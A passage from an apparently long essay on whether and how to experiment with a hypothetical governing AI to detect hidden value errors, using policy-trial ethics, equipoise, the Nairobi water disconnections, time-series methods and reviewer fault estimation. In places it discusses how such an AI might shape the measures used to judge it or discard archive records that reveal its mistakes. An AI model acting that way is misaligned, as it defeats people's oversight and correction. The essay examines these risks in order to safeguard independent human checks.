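These rules temporarily accept unequal laws in order to find a better one. Under a 2003 law, local experiments can last up to five years and be extended by up to three. Eight years is long enough to test school hours but too short to reveal a harm that takes a generation to appear. The exception for rights and freedoms protects residents, but it also prevents experiments under Article 72 from revealing a governing AI's mistakes about those freedoms.

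A government can also reduce inequality by giving every town the policy and drawing lots only for the order. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* says this raises few ethical problems if every site will get the program anyway and they cannot all get it at once. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, which studies Norwegian government agencies, recommends that politicians become more willing to introduce reforms gradually and, if possible, in random order. However, a rollout that eventually reaches every town cannot by itself reveal the policy's longest-run effects.

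### Cities as laboratories

Some critics object more to experimenting on people than to the inequality. In Quillette, Johnson writes that a city is not a blank slate for "an enlightened group of social engineers to organize as they see fit." He doubts that MacAskill's charter cities are compatible with democracy, because a wide range of economic systems would be unlikely to emerge if residents could choose. He adds that cultures grow from the bottom up, so nobody can manage or test them from above.

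The school day shows why this objection has force. Suppose that the AI tries a six-hour day in half the towns and a twelve-hour day in the other half for two years, then adopts six hours everywhere. The twelve-hour towns lose 36 points a year, or 72 in all. Under the old nine-hour day they would have lost 9 points a year indefinitely. So eight years after the trial began, even the twelve-hour towns have made up their loss, and every later year is a gain. But a student who was sixteen at the start had two years of twelve-hour days and left school before the shorter day arrived, so that student was never compensated.

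Popper and Hänni (2023), in *Moral Experiments*, defend taking some risks of this kind. They argue that acting teaches people things about right and wrong that they could not learn by thinking alone, and that others benefit from this knowledge too. They acknowledge the objection that an experimenter may "victimize someone locally for the sake of others in the future". They reply that someone who refuses to experiment allows themselves to go on doing harm later, often more harm.

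Their central examples are personal choices, such as whether to tell a friend that a dress doesn't suit her, but their argument is more worrying on a larger scale. They show that moral information is worth more when more decisions remain. In one example, it is worth 100 units for every remaining day of life. If a governing AI were built to last for millions of years, the same calculation would justify almost any harm to the towns in the first trial. Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs a limit on how badly people may be treated in a trial, however much could be learned from it.

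Defenders of experiments can also point out that giving every community the same policy can do harm too. A nine-hour school day in every town affects children without their agreement, and nobody has checked whether it is good for them. It is like an experiment with no control group. If the policy is harmful, it could continue for much longer than a trial would.

The remaining difference is purpose. An official who sets a nine-hour day because she believes in it is trying to serve the children, even if she is mistaken, but if she sets a twelve-hour day only to see what happens, she is using them. The objection is weaker if every policy in the trial has some informed people who sincerely recommend it for the towns that get it.

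### Do people object to the experiment or the policy?

Some people object to an experiment even though they would accept either of its policies for everyone. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections. Some participants read that he had safety precautions printed on doctors' badges, and others read that he put them on posters. A third group read that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other and would later adopt whichever saved more lives. Participants often rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy. Results were similar across nine subject areas, including health care, poverty reduction and self-driving cars.

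In *Critical Condition* (2020), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn concluded instead that people who object to an experiment usually dislike a policy it tests. Across six studies, participants judged either a company's policy change or an experiment that tested it. When people found all the policies acceptable, they also accepted the experiment. When they found a policy unacceptable, they rated an experiment that included it as more acceptable than the policy itself.

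The same researchers explained in *The minimum mean paradox* (2019) how Meyer and colleagues' method could make people appear to dislike experiments. The table gives an invented example in which everyone rates the options from 1 to 5 and gives the experiment the same rating as the policy they like less.

| Participants | Badge | Poster | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half prefer the badge | 5 | 3 | 3 |
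| Half prefer the poster | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The experiment's average rating is a full point below that of either policy, although nobody rates it lower than the policy they like less. To rule this out, researchers have to ask the same person about both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did so in five studies with 1,955 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. They found that people often disapproved of an experiment even when they approved of both policies. The paradox can therefore inflate the effect but does not explain all of it.

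If residents in a trial that might be run under a governing AI object mainly to a particular policy, organizers can leave it out. If they object to drawing lots at all, organizers would have to persuade them or do without their support. But these studies measure what people think of experiments, and a practice's popularity doesn't determine whether it is right.

### When the experimenter is also the ruler

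Most of these replies assume that the experimenter answers to the people in the experiment. Rost questions whether this could be true of an AI far more capable than any human institution in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as non-domination. On this view, you are unfree if anyone, even a perfectly kind ruler, has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it.

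Rost imagines an AI that at least tries to fulfill a limited mandate, which people periodically renew. People could also legally overrule or dissolve it. He argues that the AI would still dominate them, because legal power is not enough without the practical ability to use it. Legislators can control a central bank because they can tell whether it meets its inflation target, question its officials and change its mandate. But people might be unable to judge the decisions of a vastly more capable AI or to enforce a decision against it.

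The permission of a town council would then mean little. The AI might draft the proposal for the trial, forecast its effects, advise the councilors and decide the town's next budget. If the council voted in favor, the residents might want the trial, or they might only see no safe way to refuse. The Ottawa Statement raises a similar concern about employees and others low in a hierarchy, and tells ethics committees to pay special attention to how researchers recruit them. In a town that depends on the AI for everything, this concern would apply to everyone, including the councilors.

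Rost considers the objection that judging a superhuman AI by standards designed for human governments guarantees his result. He replies that not every arrangement fails these standards, since existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission get mixed results. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that non-domination is the right standard. Someone who cares only about how well people live may accept a ruler they cannot control. Rost's argument is also weaker for a less capable AI, which people might be able to oversee as they oversee a central bank.

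If experiments were banned and the AI gave all its towns the same policy, it would have just as much power over them, and people would have less evidence with which to challenge it. Rost discusses the view that people could accept an authority whose reasoning they don't understand if they can compare its record with a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Deliberate variation can help to supply that estimate. But he warns that a vastly more capable AI could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it. This danger is a reason for people to choose the policies, draw the lots, keep the data and be able to stop the trial without the AI's help.

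### What does voluntary choice cost?

If communities chose their own policies, no outsider would have to impose them. A majority would still bind the minority in each town, as in any local vote, but residents could see who made the decision and reverse it. The evidence would be weaker, however, because towns that choose a short school day may differ from the others in ways that affect how they fare.

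Medical researchers also face this choice between consent and evidence. *Optimizing pharmacologic treatment for neonatal opioid withdrawal syndrome (OPTimize NOW)* describes a trial of hospitals' approaches to treating babies born dependent on opioids. Its planners asked for a waiver of consent because they feared that requiring consent would skew the sample toward mothers and babies with stable circumstances and less severe dependency. Similarly, the towns that a governing AI harms most might be the least able to organize a vote on joining a trial.

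One compromise is to let communities decide whether to take part and then draw lots among the volunteers. The American smoking trial COMMIT recruited its communities before randomly choosing one in each pair for the intervention. The lottery keeps the comparison fair, but the result may not apply to towns that stayed out. If few towns volunteered, the trial would also be less likely to detect an effect. With only five towns in each group, for example, researchers would probably miss the 6-point effect of the school day.

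A stronger form of consent would let towns refuse after the draw. Suppose half the towns in each group refuse and stay at nine hours. The contrast between the groups falls from 6 points to 3, so researchers need four times as many towns to detect it. They must still count each town that refused as part of its assigned group, because leaving those towns out would bring back the differences that the lottery removed.

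When communities share a value error, the greatest harm may be that some policies are never tried. Towns will mostly volunteer for policies they find attractive. Johnson asks whether you would vote to become a subject of the anarchist communitarian experiment, and he expects the answer to be no. Relying on volunteers protects people from bad policies, but it also excludes good ones that seem strange to them. If residents think nine hours is a normal school day, no town may ever volunteer to try six.

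## May a control community be left without what others receive?

A held-out control community goes without all of the governing AI's decisions, perhaps for a generation, whereas a trial of school hours changes one policy for a few years. The better the AI governs, the more the control community's residents lose. If the AI finds a treatment for dementia and halves the number of road deaths, they will keep dying of dementia and road accidents at the old rates. They will probably be poorer too. They are asked to accept this because the AI might be making a mistake nobody has noticed.

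### Equipoise in medicine and in policy

Doctors who run clinical trials face a smaller version of this problem, because some of their patients will get the worse treatment. Many appeal to equipoise, which London defines in *Equipoise* (2020) as uncertainty about the relative merits of a set of treatments or policies. Benjamin Freedman's principle of clinical equipoise, proposed in 1987, permits a trial only if medical experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better.

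Clinical equipoise rests on a doctor's duty to act in each patient's medical interest, and an economist who tests housing policy has no such duty. MacKay's *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018) therefore starts from the duties of governments. A government owes its residents goods such as security, education and health care, so it owes them the best proven policy that respects their rights and that it could afford to sustain. Under MacKay's principle of policy equipoise, a government may run a randomized trial of such policies only if, for each one, experts either know that it is better than this standard or reasonably disagree about whether it is. *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine as analogous* argues that clinical equipoise can have no equivalent in policy.

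MacKay, in *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, says that equipoise can hold even if 70 percent of experts favor one policy. Equipoise could hold for a control community when the AI first takes over, since nobody would yet have seen it govern.

### When only the benefits are visible

Suppose that after five years the governed towns have fewer deaths, higher wages and less crime than the control community. Some people fear that the AI is slowly weakening friendships, but nobody has evidence either way. Whether equipoise still holds depends on how we treat the unknown effect on friendship.

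MacKay considers a strict test, the dominance view, on which one policy is superior only if experts expect it to do better on every outcome that affects people's basic interests. The AI would fail this test because its effect on friendship is uncertain, so the control community could continue without it. MacKay rejects the view partly because it would let researchers justify withholding almost anything by adding one more unknown outcome to their list.

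MacKay discusses a program in Zambia that gave poor families with young children about $12 a month. Researchers already knew that cash transfers improve food security and school enrollment, but were unsure about their effects on children's nutrition and health. MacKay thinks the grant was clearly better than giving nothing. On his "greatest value" view, one policy is superior to another if experts expect it to produce a more valuable set of outcomes, given how important each outcome is and how much the policy changes it. An outcome they know nothing about doesn't count for or against either policy.

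By this test, the AI is superior and the control has to end. That is reasonable for a cash grant, but here it is circular. A shared value error would count against the AI only once someone had evidence of it, and by then people would have ended the control that might have supplied that evidence. Williams argues that nearly every society has committed serious wrongs without knowing it, which suggests that the error is more than a bare possibility. But the control's residents may also be living with a hidden moral error, so this argument doesn't show that they are better off.

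People might also disagree about how much the known benefits matter. 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programs, quotes a definition under which equipoise exists when "reasonable and informed stakeholders disagree on the optimal policy." Someone who cares deeply about self-government might reasonably prefer the control community even after seeing the death rates. A control made up of such people would not deprive anyone of a life they wanted. However, MacKay points out that people whose values make them indifferent between two policies probably also behave differently from everyone else, so researchers could learn less from them about other towns.

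Scarcity can justify a control group even without equipoise. The Zambian researchers defended their lottery on the grounds that the ministry could not yet pay for every family. New York's Homebase program, which helps people avoid homelessness, served about 5,500 households a year and turned away 1,500, so a trial that denied help to 207 did not increase the number who went without. A governing AI might also start with only some towns. But once it ran a thousand towns, it could probably take on another with few extra resources, so scarcity would no longer justify leaving one out.

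### Stopping at the first clear benefit

Equipoise has to last throughout the trial. MacKay explains that if the results convince medical experts that one treatment is better, the doctors must stop the trial and give all the participants the better treatment. Researchers usually plan for this with a stopping rule, which states in advance what result would end the trial early. The rule has to be stricter than an ordinary significance test. Even if the AI had no effect, analysts who tested for a difference every year for 20 years at the 5 percent threshold, with the same amount of new data each year, would have about a 25 percent chance of finding one.

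A stricter threshold doesn't help with harms that come later than the benefits. Suppose the AI immediately raises a town's rating by 6 points, through better medicine and higher wages, but its neglect of friendship lowers the rating by half a point every year. After two years, the governed towns are 5 points ahead. If there are enough control towns to make this gap statistically clear, the rule ends the trial and the control towns adopt the AI. In the towns governed from the start, the harm cancels out the benefit by year 12. By year 20, those towns are 4 points worse off than they would have been without the AI, and no control towns remain for comparison. Facebook's clickbait experiment, in which an early gain in activity turned into a loss, showed the same problem over a shorter period.

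The organizers could instead name the slow harm they fear and the year by which it should be visible, and agree to end the control early only if its residents fall below a minimum standard of health and safety. This would preserve the evidence, but it would require people to keep living without benefits that everyone can see. The deadline would at least prevent the organizers from extending the control indefinitely by naming new harms.

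### Cutting off water in Nairobi

A trial in Kenya shows how people argue about actual harm of this kind. Between 2014 and 2018, Nairobi's water utility brought piped water and sewerage to about 137,000 people in poor settlements. Property owners agreed to pay their bills and repay a connection loan, and their contracts allowed the utility to disconnect them if they didn't. Many never paid anything. Service was also getting worse. In one settlement, the share of compounds that had received water in the past week fell from 95 to 40 percent.

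In *Enforcing Payment for Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Slums*, Coville, Galiani and colleagues (2020) tested two remedies with the utility. In one experiment, staff visited tenants to explain the debt, but the visits had no effect on payment. In the other, the researchers randomly selected streets, then 327 indebted compounds on those streets to receive disconnection notices. The utility delivered 299 of the notices and cut off 97 compounds that did not pay. Within a month, 41 percent of the selected compounds had made a payment, compared with 11 percent of the others. In a survey nine months later, the researchers found no clear change in tenants' relations with their landlords, their political activity or their children's health. They concluded that enforcement improved the utility's finances "without incurring political costs".

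Many readers were outraged. Devex's *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics* reports that critics noticed a footnote saying the utility had rarely disconnected people in slums, which suggested that residents had lost their water for the sake of research. The political scientist Raul Pacheco-Vega said that if there was no backlash, it was because people lacked the political capital to protest safely. Kwame Owino, who heads a Kenyan think tank, replied that a Kenyan utility had asked for these methods to be tested and that the researchers were not to blame for that.

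Africa Is a Country's *When economists shut off your water* (2023) adds interviews with owners who had lost their supply. One described how his 95-year-old grandmother and a disabled woman had to use basins as toilets. The article also notes that the tenants had never signed the contracts, and that many owners had stopped paying because so little water came.

Coville and colleagues defend the trial at length in a revised version, *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements*. They write that the utility was already planning to enforce its contracts, and that the trial exempted most eligible compounds. Owners received at least five warnings and could appeal on grounds of hardship, and tenants could buy water from kiosks. Most disconnected compounds got their water back after the owners agreed to a payment plan. The survey found no evidence of lower well-being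 among tenants.

That survey could easily have missed serious harm. It took place in autumn, after most of the disconnected compounds had their water back, and its averages would not show a grandmother's humiliation the previous December. The trial had also cut off fewer than a third of the compounds selected for a notice. Assuming that a notice alone did no harm, and given the survey's margin of error, the trial would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting harm only if disconnected tenants were about one standard deviation worse off.

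Much of the dispute is about how many compounds would have been disconnected without the trial. The ethics board at the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action at first withheld approval because it wanted to know whether the study would make disconnection more likely. It approved the trial after the researchers said it would not, according to the organization's *IPA IRB response to concerns* (2020). The researchers later supported this by noting that 8 percent of compounds in two settlements outside the study were disconnected, compared with 2.9 percent in the study. But the first figure counts every compound without service on the day of a visit, while the second counts only those that the trial cut off. Another 28 of the 327 selected compounds had lost service before the notices arrived. The comparison therefore doesn't settle the question.

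Both sides also appeal to equipoise, but mean different things by it. Coville and colleagues say there was genuine uncertainty about the policy's overall costs and benefits. For Africa Is a Country, equipoise requires uncertainty about which group's treatment is better for the people in the study, and few would think a family might be better off without water. Withholding the AI from a control community could meet the first standard for much longer than the second, because it might be useful to the world while plainly being worse for the residents.

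MacKay, in *Enforcing Payment for Water Services*, criticizes the defense that participants were treated no worse than they would otherwise have been. He argues that in an unjust society this standard would allow researchers to treat people very badly. He compares the case with 15 trials in the 1990s that tested whether a short course of the drug AZT would stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Some of the women received a placebo, although a longer course was known to work. Defenders said that the countries' health systems could not afford the longer course. MacKay does not judge the Nairobi case, because he would first need to know whether the utility could afford to supply people who didn't pay.

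By MacKay's standard, a control community can't be justified just by showing that its residents are no worse off than if nobody had built the AI, because they may be entitled to what their government could now provide. The affordability defense would also be weaker than in the AZT trials if extending the AI's benefits to one more town cost little.

### One percent for twenty years

A defender of controls could look at the total instead. Suppose 1 percent of people live in the control for 20 years and each loses 5 points a year. Averaged over the whole population, that costs 0.01 × 20 × 5 = 1 point per person. Suppose also that a shared error would cost everyone else 5 points a year for the following 80 years, and that the control has a 50 percent chance of exposing it. If the error exists, the control saves an average of 0.5 × 0.99 × 80 × 5 = 198 points per person. It therefore pays if the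 probability of the error is greater than

1/198 ≈ 0.5%

This assumes that people correct the error at once and completely, that they would not have found it any other way, and that the control never raises a false alarm. It counts a point as equally valuable no matter who gets it or when. It also ignores any harm the error does during the first 20 years.

The most doubtful assumption is that the control has a 50 percent chance of exposing the error. If the AI's benefits raise a town's rating by 5 points and its error lowers it by 5, the governed towns and the control will have the same average rating. The error could then be detected only on a separate measure, such as a scale of friendship. If it lowered scores on that scale by 5 points, and towns' scores had a standard deviation of 5, four control towns out of 400 would have about a 50 percent chance of revealing it. One control town out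 of 100 would also put 1 percent of people in the control group, but would have only about a 17 percent chance of revealing the error.

| Assumptions | Error probability at which the control breaks even |
|---|---|
| As stated | 0.5% |
| 17% chance of exposing the error | 1.5% |
| People would find the error anyway after 10 more years | 4% |
| Both of these changes | 12% |
| 10% of people in the control instead of 1% | 5.6% |

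So the case for a control community is strong if people expect an error to last for generations and have no other way to find it, and much weaker otherwise.

Even a very favorable total doesn't show how the gains and losses are distributed. If the probability of the error is 1 percent, each person outside the control can expect to gain 2 points, spread over 80 years, while each person inside loses 100. The gains add up to nearly twice the losses, but no one experiences the total. The total loss would be the same if a tenth as many people each lost ten times as much, or 50 points a year, although most of us would find that far worse. A woman in the control whose son dies of a curable disease can accept every number in the calculation and still ask why he had to die for it.

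The best answer may be that the lottery was fair. Before the draw, everyone had a 1 percent chance of losing 100 points, an expected loss of 1 point, against an expected gain of about 2. A self-interested person might have agreed to that. But a 70-year-old would have had little to gain from changes that start 20 years later, and people don't usually lose their claim to medicine because a gamble once looked reasonable. Equipoise can't justify the control either, because the calculation assumes that the control is worse for its residents.

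### Children and the right to leave

Some residents would have been born after the draw and so never taken part in it. Parents may choose an unusual way of life for their children, and some raise them in remote or strict religious communities. But few people think parents may refuse a child a safe cure for a fatal illness, so parents can't agree to that on the child's behalf for the sake of research either. Children in governed towns haven't consented to the AI's possible errors, but they get its benefits.

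One response is to admit only adults and end the control before anyone has children there. We would then learn nothing from it about how the AI affects childhood, one of the slow effects people most need to understand. A better response is to guarantee every child modern medical care and enough education to make a life elsewhere. The control would no longer show what happens to children without that care, but its schools could still choose their own hours and methods.

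Everyone should also be able to leave. Organizers would have to pay for moving and retraining, because a legal right to leave is not enough for someone who has no savings or whose qualifications are useless in a governed town. If a quarter of the residents left and came to live like their new neighbors, but analysts kept counting them with the control, a 5-point difference between the groups would shrink to 3.75 points. Detecting it would take about 1.8 times as many towns. Analysts could also easily misread the departures, since people would leave for cures and wages they could see. A half-empty control town would therefore be evidence of the AI's visible benefits, but would provide little evidence about a hidden error.

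### Paying people and sharing medicine

Compensation could spread the burden more fairly. For each person inside the control, ninety-nine people outside it could contribute a little. But if the payments raised the control's ratings by 3 points, the AI would look 3 points worse than it was. Analysts could estimate this effect by making the same payments in a few governed towns, chosen by lot. Paying residents after the control ends would interfere less, though some would die before then and others would borrow against the money. Large payments might also draw in people too poor to refuse, and money cannot make up for some losses, such as the death of a child.

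It would usually be better to share the AI's discoveries while leaving the residents to govern themselves. They could have its vaccines, drugs and crop varieties and still decide how to run their hospitals and farms. If this reduced their loss from 5 points a year to 1, the break-even probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 percent.

Sharing can even improve the evidence about values. In the earlier example, the AI's good decisions added 20 points and its shared error took away 15, so governed towns scored 5 points higher than the control and the error stayed hidden. Suppose that 16 of the 20 points come from medicine and technology. If the control has those too, the governed towns score 11 points lower, and people can see that something is wrong. The comparison no longer measures what the AI's inventions are worth, but people could study that in other ways.

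Sharing might also restore equipoise. MacKay allows a trial when the known advantages of two policies balance and experts are still uncertain about another important outcome. If both groups have the proven cures, the main remaining question is who should make the decisions, and informed people could disagree about that for a long time.

Some benefits can't be separated from government, such as honest courts or roads planned to prevent accidents. The shared medicine would also reflect some of the AI's priorities. If the AI gave too little weight to old people's lives and neglected research on dementia, the control community would lack dementia drugs too, and comparing it with the governed towns would not reveal the neglect. Residents who depended on the AI for insulin might also be afraid to make decisions it disliked. To avoid this dependence, the AI's operators could publish the formulas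 and let the control community, or an independent supplier, make the drugs.

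## Can a shared error be found without comparing communities?

Living in a control community, without the governing AI, is hard, so people would prefer to find the AI's shared errors another way. They could compare the governed communities with their own past, use what they know about how a policy works, or argue directly about whether the policy is right. These methods avoid that hardship but depend on other assumptions.

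### Before and after

On 10 January 2005, Italy banned smoking in public places throughout the country, so no Italian region could serve as a control. Researchers can evaluate a change like this with an interrupted time series. They measure an outcome at regular intervals before and after the change, and project the earlier trend forward as the baseline. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) applies this method to the Italian ban, using 59 months of hospital records. It estimates that admissions for heart attacks and other acute coronary events fell about 11 percent below the projection (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 16).

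In a later correction, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) give the general model, which in simpler notation is

outcome = a + bT + cX + d(T − T₀)X

Here T is the time since the records began and T₀ is the time of the change. X is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The earlier trend starts at a and rises by b per year, c is the sudden change in level, and d is the change in trend.

Suppose one AI takes over every town at once, after ten years in which the average life rating rose steadily from 60 to 65. Its medicine immediately raises the rating by 4 points, but its neglect of friendship lowers the yearly change by 0.8 points. Ten years later the rating is 66, which is a point higher than when the AI took over but 4 points lower than if the earlier trend had continued. People can see this loss by comparing the rating with the earlier trend, even though every town has the AI.

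The correction matters because the original equation multiplied d by T instead of T − T₀. With these ratings, the original equation would give c = 12. An analyst who took that for the immediate gain would think the gain was three times its actual size.

According to *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, the key assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else affected it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out that Italian hospitals had been gradually adopting a new blood test for coronary events since 2000, which could have changed how many events they recorded.

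The assumption is hardest to defend when many things change together. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* notes that a highly publicized incident often prompts several reforms at about the same time, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of one. A governing AI might change schools, hospitals and taxes in its first month. The break in the series would give only the net effect of all its decisions, as would a comparison with a control community. If people had turned to the AI during a crisis, ratings might have recovered without it. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* examines learning losses from school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. It finds that the method can work with few time points but is difficult to use with several interventions or a curved trend.

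Slow harms are also a problem, because the projection becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs. Suppose chance moves the yearly rating by about 1 point around a straight trend, and people have ten years of records. Their projection will typically be off by about 1.1 points after five years and 3.8 points after thirty. With forty years of earlier records, the error after thirty years would be about 0.7 points, but it is doubtful that the trend would have stayed straight for so long.

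Undoing a policy can provide much stronger evidence. *False Dichotomies and Health Policy Research Designs* describes a New Hampshire policy that limited poor patients to three publicly funded prescriptions. Among patients who took several drugs, prescriptions immediately fell by half. Advocacy groups sued, and after about a year the state replaced the limit with a charge of one dollar per prescription. Use then rose almost to its old level. Another event could explain the fall only if it began and ended at the same times as the limit.

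People under a governing AI could suspend one of its policies everywhere for a year and then restore it, so that no town would be treated worse than another. This would reveal harms that appear and disappear quickly, but a year is too short to rebuild a hospital's staff or a lost friendship. Comparing records from before and after the AI took over would not reveal an error that the towns already had and the AI kept, such as a nine-hour school day, because the policy would not have changed.

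### Who keeps the old records?

Old records help only if they measure the same thing as the new ones. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that a change in how people collect data can bias the result, especially if it coincides with the policy. If the AI rewrote the residents' survey in its first month, a jump in ratings could come from the new questions. People could guard against this by running the old survey alongside the new one for several years.

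They should also not leave the only archive with the AI. Even an honest system has to decide what to keep, and one that gives little weight to friendship might discard the records that would show it was neglecting friendship. Independent libraries could hold complete copies and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents, before the AI takes over. Anyone could later use the fingerprint to check whether a file had been altered, but not whether the original was accurate.

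Archivists should keep raw material as well as statistics. Patterson could measure lead in ancient bones even though nobody had measured it when those people were alive. Similarly, letters, school timetables and recordings of town meetings might let researchers look for a harm that nobody had thought to survey. But archives only show how people lived and what they valued, including their moral mistakes.

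### Recovering the missing intercept

Historical data can also reveal the part of a policy's effect that comparing places misses. In the earlier tax-break example, comparing towns showed a gain, although raising the tax break everywhere caused a loss. An analyst could check whether ratings fall in years when the average tax break rises. But if the AI raises tax breaks whenever it expects a recession, ratings will fall in those years even if the tax breaks are harmless.

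Governments also change their spending in response to the economy, and Matthes and colleagues use differences between regions to get around this problem. They start from earlier estimates of how strongly each region's spending responds to a national increase and how much local spending raises local output. The estimates might predict, for example, that when the national government decides to spend more, spending and output rise more in Virginia than in Wisconsin, by specific amounts. Other events would produce a different pattern.

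The method uses this pattern in each year's data to estimate how much of the change in spending was a shock that came from policy itself. It then measures how national output responds to these shocks over time. This response includes the effects common to all regions, so it supplies the missing intercept. In practice, a single statistical model does all of this and accounts for the uncertainty in the earlier estimates.

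Matthes and colleagues applied the method to military spending in American states from 1967 to 2006. An earlier comparison of states had found that one more dollar of local spending raised local output by $1.43 relative to other states. Matthes and colleagues estimate that a dollar raises national output by $0.91. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that effects common to all the states cancel about 50 cents of the local gain.

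The national estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent probability range from $0.46 to $1.41. It also depends heavily on the researchers' starting estimate of $0.80, with a range of $0.38 to $1.55, which they based on earlier research. They conclude that forty years of annual data contain little information about the national effect, even though the method identifies the spending shocks well. They got a more precise result in a second application, on stock market wealth and employment, which used quarterly data from more than 2,500 counties.

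The method requires a policy to affect some places more than others, and Matthes and colleagues say it suits shocks that recur. A governing AI that treated every town alike would leave no regional pattern. If its value error also stayed the same from its first day, there would be no change over time to study. People could create suitable data by having the AI repeatedly raise and lower a policy by different amounts in different towns, but the military spending example suggests they might need many decades of annual records.

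### When the majority is wrong

People can sometimes recognize an error from what they know about how the world works. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) discusses scientific databases that a language model builds by reading published papers. Their own database records how strongly an electric field changes the way various crystals bend light. The model can misread a digit or a unit, and researchers can copy one another's mistakes.

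If most papers are right, researchers can find a mistake by looking for the value that differs from the others. But Manoj and colleagues argue that once most papers share a systematic error, statistics alone cannot distinguish it from the truth. Researchers then need physics or information about where each value came from (its provenance).

Suppose the true value is 15, and three papers report it while seven report 150. The median is 150, so the three correct values look like mistakes. If researchers discover that all seven papers copied a single misprint, they can count the seven as one source, which puts the correct value in the majority. They might also be able to reject 150 because it violates a known physical law.

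Both kinds of knowledge helped with the real database. One paper's figures for two properties of a crystal implied that a third should be about 103, but the database had 10.73. Someone had confused two units that differ by a factor of ten, and the researchers could see this without checking a second paper. In another case, a value of 110 for cadmium telluride looked far too high. The researchers traced it to its source and found that "110" described a direction in the crystal and that the paper gave the value as 15.5.

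Manoj and colleagues also examined 112 values that their system had accepted from three difficult papers, and found that 30 were defective. Simple checks, mostly rules about which values a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of the 30. The other nine were plausible enough to pass, for example because a correct number had a wrong but permissible label.

People could also use provenance to investigate a governing AI. If a thousand towns close their small hospitals because of one sentence in the AI's instructions, the closures reflect one opinion, and they are weaker evidence that small hospitals are wasteful than a thousand independent decisions would be. People can then examine the reasons for that sentence.

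Knowing how a practice works can also reveal its harms. Suppose children in every town spend nine hours at school, two on buses and one and a half on homework, and sleep for ten. That leaves an hour and a half for meals, washing, family and friends, so they must be missing something important. We can see this without finding a town with a shorter school day.

Even so, we cannot use arithmetic to work out how much children's free time matters. We can check whether an AI's values are consistent, but that is a weaker test than checking a claim against a law of physics. Suppose the AI claims to count everyone's life equally, but will spend $100,000 to give a 40-year-old one more year of life and won't spend $20,000 to do the same for an 80-year-old. Its decisions contradict its stated values, so people can find the problem without comparing any towns. If the AI openly gave less weight to old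 people's lives, the same decisions would be consistent, and this check would find nothing wrong.

### Counting the faults nobody found

Reviewers will miss some faults, and they can try to estimate how many. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

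Suppose two reviewers separately examine the AI's plans. One finds 30 faults and the other finds 40, and 24 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 24 of the first reviewer's 30 faults, or 80 percent. If she also found 80 percent of all the faults, the total is

30 × 40 / 24 = 50

Together the reviewers found 46 different faults, so they would conclude that they had missed only four. Now suppose there are another 30 faults that neither of them can see, perhaps because both share the AI's values. The true total is 80, and they have missed 34. But the estimate is still 50, because these 30 faults don't affect any of the three numbers in the formula.

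The estimate can be too low even if the reviewers have some chance of finding every fault. Suppose each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of finding each of 50 obvious faults and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 50 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer will find 45 faults, including 32 or 33 that the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 62 instead of 100.

AI models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so two of them could agree closely and produce a falsely reassuring estimate. People with very different lives, such as a nurse and a farmer, might do better. But if each reviewer looked only for faults in their own field, they would find few of the same faults, and the estimate would be too high.

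Organizers can also test reviewers by planting known faults in copies of the AI's plans that nobody will carry out, then counting how many the reviewers find. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted faults, they seem to find about three-quarters of faults. If they also report 45 real faults, the plans probably contain about 60 real faults in total, provided these are no harder to find than the planted ones.

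Manoj and colleagues tested their physics checks by altering ten values in reliable data, one at a time. The checks detected eight of the changes and missed two, whose effects were small compared with the measurement uncertainty.

A test with planted errors can expose careless reviewers, but organizers can plant only faults that they recognize. The Romans, as Williams notes, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice. A Roman official could have tested reviewers by hiding an order for a human sacrifice among a city's plans, and they might all have found it without listing slavery as a fault.

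### How did people come to see slavery as wrong?

Slavery also shows that people can sometimes recognize a wrong that their society accepts. In 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest to their fellow Quakers, some of whom owned slaves. They appealed to the golden rule. They also reminded readers that people at sea feared Turkish crews would capture them and sell them into slavery, and asked how enslaving Africans was any better.

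The four men took a principle their readers already accepted and applied it to people the readers had left out. Their argument did not depend on how a colony without slaves was faring. Anyone who disagreed had to find a difference between the two cases that could justify treating them differently. Someone could use the same kind of argument against an AI that closes small hospitals, by asking the people who approve of the policy whether they would still accept it at age 80.

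Moral argument can challenge a value directly, even if every community shares it and every index reflects it. But it works only if people hold at least one sound principle that conflicts with that value, and they may respond by giving up the principle instead. In the 1850s, the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh made his defense of slavery more consistent but even worse by arguing that slavery would be good for white laborers too. Moral argument can also create new errors, as when many eugenicists in the early twentieth century defended forced sterilization as a duty to future generations.

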